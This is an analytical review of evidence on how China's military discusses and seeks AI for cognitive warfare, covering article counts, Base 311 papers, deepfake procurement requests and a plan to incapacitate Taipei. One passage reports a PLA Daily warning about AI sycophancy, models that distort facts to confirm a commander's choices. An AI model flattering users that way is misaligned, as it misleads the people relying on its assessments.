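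| Use of AI | Articles | Share of the 132 on AI | Share of all 370 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military decision-making | 40 | 30% | 11% |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 | 20% | 7% |
| Cognitive domain operations | 14 | 11% | 4% |
| Situational awareness | 10 | 8% | 3% |
| Other or unsorted | 41 | 31% | 11% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with Takagi's earlier claim that direct control of the enemy's will is the "core operational concept" of intelligentized warfare. Nearly three times as many articles dealt with decision-making, which mostly meant helping the PLA's own commanders decide faster. Some writers imagined giving a language model accounts of ancient wars and asking it for parallels. Later models would write whole operational plans, and eventually AI would dominate decisions on the battlefield.

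The 14 articles mention brain-computer interfaces, but the methods Takagi describes are mainly about persuasion. The PLA would analyse social groups with big data, push deepfakes to people's devices through recommendation algorithms, and use browsing and shopping records to tailor messages, as Western advertisers do. It would also use language models to analyse public opinion and write disinformation. Takagi does not mention Pang's miniature intruders in his account of the articles.

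The count gives a short comment the same weight as an influential argument, and it measures what editors chose to print, which may differ from what the PLA pays for or keeps secret. The categories cover only articles on AI, so the 14 show how often writers linked cognitive operations to AI but are weak evidence of the PLA's interest in propaganda as a whole. The year was also unusual, since ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022 and military writers everywhere were trying to work out what it meant. Still, the count shows that someone who read only the essays on mind control would get a distorted idea of what the PLA was discussing.

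*How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan* (Takagi, 2026) extends Takagi's reading to 2024. He reports that practical uses still dominated and that writers discussed cognitive operations mainly as mass persuasion. He concludes that China's most ambitious concepts, especially intimidating elites and directly manipulating senior decision-makers, "remain largely theoretical". These include the kind of scenario he had taken from Pang four years earlier. He now says that people often misunderstand China's aims as "mind control", an interpretation his first article had partly encouraged. He still thinks China has advanced significantly, but mostly in practical uses of AI.

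A broader sample supports this. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 Chinese journals and newspapers, along with statements by senior officers. It found that the PLA mainly wants AI to improve its kill chains, the sequences of steps from finding a target to striking it, by sharing data across domains, sending it faster and getting several AI agents to work together. Logistics also came up often. Cognitive operations are not among the study's main findings. The two samples may overlap, so the study is not fully independent confirmation, but it did not depend on one newspaper.

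### The PLA's published doubts

Takagi found that Chinese theorists do recognize the weaknesses of AI, contrary to what some American experts had suggested. In the 2023 articles, they warn that unmanned weapons might escape control or strike first by accident, and that fighting could move faster than political leaders can follow. They also explain that machine learning needs large amounts of labelled data, whereas intercepted messages and reconnaissance images arrive unlabelled, and the enemy tries to fill them with deception. One argument is that ChatGPT can give only random answers on military subjects that its training data did not cover.

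These worries predate ChatGPT. An essay in *PLA Daily* (May 2020) warned that states would rush unreliable systems into service for fear of falling behind, a situation it compared to the prisoner's dilemma. It added that poisoned data could mislead the algorithms, that human supervision might weaken or disappear, and that shorter decision times would increase the temptation to strike first.

Takagi says PLA writers press on despite these problems because they expect AI to change the form of war so much that today's problems will no longer matter. They like the saying that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. One comparison is with London in the early twentieth century, where 300,000 horses left the streets deep in manure until the car made the problem irrelevant. This optimistic argument could excuse almost any defect in any new technology.

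Most of the doubts concern using AI on the battlefield, where data is scarce and mistakes kill people. According to the same articles, machine learning has done well with civilian internet data, which is what online propaganda draws on. The articles therefore give much less reason to expect the PLA to hold back from using AI to generate fake news than from letting AI make command decisions.

A more recent warning, from 2026, does apply to cognitive warfare, at least indirectly. In *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, Liu reports on a *PLA Daily* article about AI models that distort facts to suit their users. The article called this a "severe threat" to command decisions, intelligence assessments and war games, because such a system could confirm a choice a commander had already made and leave out the alternatives. A planner who asked one whether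 Taiwan's public would give up after a week of blockade and disinformation could get the answer they hoped for.

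## Evidence from unit papers, procurement and operations: the Jamestown analysts and others

The officers who write essays for *PLA Daily* may never run an influence operation, so contributors to *China Brief* have tried to study the people who do more directly. They have read papers by the PLA's main psychological warfare unit and military procurement notices, and compared the papers with what Taiwan reported.

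### Six technologies and Base 311

In a 2019 article that also traced the concept's three phases, Beauchamp-Mustafaga listed methods taken from a 2018 paper by researchers at the National University of Defense Technology. The researchers named six technologies, of which three affect how a person thinks and functions and three work below the threshold of awareness.

| Technology | Level | Purpose |
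|---|---|---|
| Cognitive survey | Conscious | Turn psychological indicators into signals that show an adversary's perceptions, motives and emotions |
| Cognitive interference | Conscious | Cause confusion, psychological damage or hallucinations with light, electromagnetic waves or microwaves |
| Cognitive strengthening | Conscious | Improve the mental abilities of one's own side |
| Subliminal information processing | Subliminal | Collect and prepare material |
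| Subliminal information implantation | Subliminal | Hide messages in other content and create synthetic content |
| Subliminal information detection | Subliminal | Presumably, find such messages when an enemy uses them |

This is a university research agenda, and it doesn't show that anyone had built the devices. A second paper from 2018 is better evidence because computer engineers in an operational unit wrote it. They worked at Base 311, the PLA's leading psychological warfare unit, which was then part of the Strategic Support Force. They drafted the paper in May and published it in October, a month before Taiwan's elections, and named Facebook, Twitter and the messaging app LINE as platforms for cognitive domain operations.

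The engineers also admitted that the PLA had done "little research on the technology and equipment" for such operations on mainstream social networks. They wanted better big data analysis, language processing and deep learning to help them plant subliminal messages, synthesise voices, spread propaganda and analyse the mood of internet users. To save money, they suggested buying or renting equipment from civilian companies while "ensuring secrecy". The engineers had some reason to exaggerate the shortage because they wanted equipment, but the paper suggests that the unit wanted to do much more than its tools allowed.

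Other papers Beauchamp-Mustafaga found are about more ordinary problems. In 2017 a graduate student at the Nanjing Political Institute explained how to post on PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board similar to Reddit. The student advised changing mainland vocabulary and sentence structure to sound more like Southern Min, the dialect used in Taiwan, because other users would otherwise easily spot the writer. In June 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released, a paper co-written by Base 311 personnel proposed replacing fake online personas with software that would write posts itself and choose when to publish them.

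The patents are much weaker evidence. Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote that the PLA had been patenting technologies for the cognitive domain since at least 2018, and he took this as a further sign of real-world application. The titles of the three patents he cites concern safety management in complex space systems, simulation of combat effectiveness, and a way of appraising equipment. Only the third title contains the words "cognitive domain", and none mentions social media or propaganda. Engineers may have been using the phrase in its older American sense, to mean the stage at which people interpret information.

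Taiwan's government said that China had interfered in the November 2018 elections through traditional and social media. Anonymous Taiwanese security officials said the Strategic Support Force drove the interference, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged that Base 311 was "likely responsible" for the disinformation. The engineers' platforms match the ones China reportedly used, which is suggestive, but these were also obvious places to reach Taiwanese voters. Other researchers suspected the party's Propaganda Department, its United Front Work Department or private contractors. The paper shows that a PLA unit was thinking about this kind of operation around the time of the elections, but it doesn't show that the unit carried out the alleged interference.

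### The illnesses in Guangzhou

Beauchamp-Mustafaga also suggested more boldly in the 2019 article that there were "indications" China was already deploying at least some of these weapons. He offered two examples, both of cognitive interference. One was the American accusation that Chinese forces had aimed lasers at pilots. The other was the June 2018 evacuation of diplomats from the US consulate in Guangzhou with unexplained illnesses that resembled brain injuries. Diplomats in Cuba had reported similar symptoms, and press reports pointed to microwave weapons.

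He acknowledged that nobody had blamed a specific country. "If nothing else", he wrote, the PLA was watching other militaries use such technologies. Even that weaker claim assumes that somebody was using them.

American officials call the illnesses, commonly known as Havana syndrome, "anomalous health incidents". In 2023 the US intelligence agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible. Most kept that view in the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025). According to The Washington Times (2026), two unnamed agencies put the chance of a foreign role at "roughly even".

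That latest assessment no longer stands. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing Director of National Intelligence, recalled both documents and ordered a further review. An official in her office told The Washington Times that the analysts had left out evidence against their conclusions and relied on an ethically flawed medical study. Rick Crawford, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, called the assessments "flawed, fraudulent, and manufactured" in *Chairman Crawford Statement on Director Gabbard's Recall* (2026).

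The recall withdrew a judgement that foreign attacks were very unlikely, but did not establish that any took place. In WJCT News' *'The Havana Syndrome' authors detail mysterious attacks on U.S. diplomats and spies* (2026), two producers of the television programme *60 Minutes* discuss their new book, in which they argue that a foreign adversary used a directed energy beam and that parts of the US government covered it up.

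Even if they are right about the weapon, the Guangzhou case should carry almost no weight as evidence that it is Chinese, let alone that the PLA has it. Ingber writes in *Tulsi Gabbard Rescinds the Intelligence* that suspicion falls on Russia, because the most important cases involved officers with experience there. The Washington Times lists both Russia and China as suspects. Some victims fell ill in a Chinese city, but that does not establish which country, if either, was responsible.

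### A phrase that is not doctrine

Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2023), in *PLA Social Media Warfare and the Cognitive Domain*, were more careful about how much to read into Chinese terms. They traced "social media warfare" to a 2015 essay in *PLA Daily* and concluded that the term is "certainly not yet a doctrinal concept". PLA writers use the term to make soldiers aware of a growing problem. Cognitive domain operations remain the PLA's main operational concept for using social media.

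They also noticed some PLA researchers putting new labels on old ideas. A 2020 essay in *PLA Daily* treated American messaging before the 2003 invasion of Iraq as social media warfare, although social media did not yet exist. Earlier PLA writers had called the same messaging public opinion warfare. A foreign analyst who counted uses of the new phrase would therefore overestimate how much the PLA's thinking had changed.

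The practical lessons PLA writers took from foreign wars were often about organisation. One author wrote in 2023 that the Israeli military had a division collecting material for social media, including biographies of Hamas leaders, before the 2014 war in Gaza began. The author wanted the PLA to develop its own professional unit.

Smith and Beauchamp-Mustafaga still maintain that China conducts such operations. They describe Base 311 as the unit "responsible for influence operations against Taiwan", without the "likely" that had qualified the narrower claim about the 2018 election. They are cautious about whether the phrase "social media warfare" has official standing, which is a separate question from how much influence work the PLA does.

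### Three articles from 2025

*China Brief* covered AI and cognitive warfare several times in 2025. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of PLA procurement documents over six months for tools based on the models of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They concede that this is a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. The contracts they list are mostly for servers and computing power.

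They also describe a debate inside the PLA. Supporters value DeepSeek's models because they need less computing power and run on Chinese chips. Researchers at an army artillery academy objected that R1, the larger model, was too big for small autonomous platforms. The more compact V3 reasoned less well and sometimes produced dangerous tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

Cheung and Lau call adoption "nascent" but warn that it leads toward a security state that combines control of data with readiness for combat. They do not discuss influence operations. Other evidence on how the PLA uses language models points mostly to office and intelligence work. FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025) relays a newspaper report that the PLA was using DeepSeek's models for non-combat work while exploring whether they could help in combat.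 Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* describes patent applications for systems that write intelligence reports from public sources and process satellite images. An officer could use such reports to decide what to tell a foreign audience, but that would be a further step.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Dissipative Warfare* expresses more alarm, with less evidence. It discusses a theory by Wang Ronghui, who borrows the idea of entropy, or disorder, from physics. In Wang's account, a country wins by keeping its own system orderly while increasing disorder in its enemy's, until the enemy can no longer operate. This kind of warfare would involve less bloodshed than a war of attrition but more political isolation, economic blockade and diplomatic pressure, and the PLA could also wage it in peacetime.

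According to the article, the PLA is "highly likely" to adopt the concept, at least to some degree, but it is too early to assess its effect. The main evidence is two essays by Wang in *PLA Daily*, published more than two years apart. The other arguments are that the theory is unusually complete and that it fits the criteria in the official textbook, the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy*. But an ambitious author would naturally write to fit those criteria. No other discussion of the idea had appeared in open sources, which is a poor sign for its adoption.

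A third article, the Jamestown Foundation's *Decoding Beijing's 'Colonization of the Mind' Narrative*, examines Beijing's accusation that the United States is engaged in "colonization of the mind". The phrase entered common use online in China in October 2024. In September 2025 a think tank under Xinhua, the state news agency, used it as the title of a report charging that American cognitive warfare subverts governments and stirs up conflict. The article does not assess the PLA's abilities. Its author worries that the accusation has become so settled that American attempts at reassurance are unlikely to change it. Commentators in China also apply it to very minor matters. One academic blamed scepticism about traditional Chinese medicine on "American ideological implants".

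### What the PLA has tried to buy

The engineers at Base 311 had complained of a lack of equipment and proposed turning to civilian companies. Five years later, PLA buyers were doing roughly that. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), drew on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA made them public largely to attract companies that had not worked with the military before.

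One request was for an "intelligent deepfake system" that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages into a "fake sample library". An operator could search the library by keyword or description, replace a person's face or head in a video, and generate new scenes with sound. Another was for software to detect deepfakes, with four detection models and three sets of test data. Buyers also wanted portable deepfake systems for Tibet, which suggests some of the intended audience lives in China.

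Other requests were about choosing whom to influence. One was for a language model that would gather "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse targets in depth. Another was for a platform that would map online communities and simulate how information spreads through them, so operators could try to predict and shape public opinion. Both tools are close to what the Base 311 engineers said they lacked.

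None of these requests shows that a company delivered the system or that anyone used it. Most of the requests in the study had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which Probasco and colleagues take as a sign of experiments and prototypes. They did not count requests by type because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so readers cannot tell whether the PLA asked for a handful of deepfake systems or hundreds. Most of the study covers other subjects, such as finding submarines and helping commanders make decisions.

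Outsiders also cannot check the documents, which are no longer online and which the authors do not cite individually because they are sensitive. The authors conclude that China's military "appears ready" to use AI to greatly expand its manipulation of information. This evidence better supports the claim that the military wants to do so, though the authors also cite separate reports that China is already using generative AI in its campaigns against Taiwan.

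### A plan for Taipei

The most detailed account of how the PLA might use cognitive operations in a war comes from a journal that it does not distribute publicly. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2026), in *Total War on Taipei*, describe an article from the March 2025 issue of *Military Art*, which the Central Military Commission oversees. Its authors include two researchers at the Academy of Military Science and an instructor from a People's Armed Police college. They propose "incapacitating" a large, unnamed city that is clearly Taipei.

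The plan has three parts, all meant to make the city give up. A blockade would cut off supplies and information. Drones, special forces and long-range artillery would kill commanders and hit runways, substations and sewage plants, while sparing facilities that would be hard to rebuild. Cognitive attacks would then use deepfakes, recommendation algorithms and "information munitions" hidden in social media videos to persuade soldiers and civilians that Beijing's cause is just and their own leaders are corrupt.

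Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga stress that this is not doctrine, but they warn against dismissing it as one ambitious researcher's outlandish idea. An article in a restricted journal is better evidence than a newspaper essay, because its authors can be specific and are writing for colleagues who plan wars. The concept also fits China's official strategy of "national total war", in which civilian institutions such as the media support the military, though China has yet to demonstrate the coordination this would need. The idea's appearance in exercises aimed at Taiwan and continued spending on the tools would be signs that the PLA was adopting it.

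Here the PLA authors give cognitive effects as much importance as firepower, but they do not expect messages to work alone. The people receiving them would be under blockade and bombardment, which makes the idea much less exotic than controlling a president's mind and much further from winning without fighting.

### Whether it works

In *The Future of China's Cognitive Warfare*, published in July 2022, Takagi had similarly argued that the war in Ukraine showed cognitive warfare alone could not win wars. Both sides had been trying to sway opinion since the invasion began, but five months later their armies were still fighting over territory.

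This is good evidence against the idea that propaganda has made armies obsolete, but it is a weaker test of the more futuristic Chinese theories. In 2022 Russia did not have the language models that appeared later, let alone a device for controlling a leader's decisions, so the war could not show whether such technologies would work. Takagi's argument leaves those theories still unproven.

PLA analysts have drawn a different lesson from the same war. Early in the war, American officials publicly predicted that it would end quickly. According to Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Chinese military analysts now call this prediction a "cognitive smoke bomb", a deliberate deception that led Russia to underestimate Ukraine. It seems more likely that the officials were simply wrong. A PLA writer made a similar leap about the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan, claiming that social media's influence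 had "surpassed even the actual war". Analysts who see a successful information campaign behind every surprising result tend to overrate what their own campaigns can do.

The most often quoted figures on Chinese influence operations come from Taiwan's National Security Bureau. It counted about 2.16 million pieces of false or biased information from China in 2024, up from 1.33 million in 2023. The bureau also found a sharp increase in disinformation, bot activity and influence operations in 2025, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication.

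These counts measure how much material the bureau found. The number can rise because China produced more, because the bureau looked harder, or because software made it easy to post the same story a thousand times. A post may be read only by other bots. Among its human readers, some will already agree and others will recognise it as propaganda. Even a real shift in opinion could have another cause, such as an election campaign or a rise in prices.

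A small example from October 2025 shows that frequent posting does not necessarily persuade people. Beijing's Taiwan Affairs Office opened a Facebook page and posted several times a day, so anyone counting posts would have seen a busy influence operation. But in the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief, Volume 25, Issue 20* (2025), its editor, Arran Hope, reports that most of the comments mocked the office or supported Taiwan, and that "angry" was by far the most common reaction to the first post. People who comment on such a page are not typical of the public, and covert accounts might do better than a page whose source is obvious.

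Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga point out a different weakness in surveys of Taiwan's will to fight, which ask people to imagine how they would react to a war. To find out what propaganda does, researchers need to expose some people to it and compare them with similar people who did not see it. Even then, the results would not easily apply to a war, because no experiment can put its participants under blockade and bombardment.
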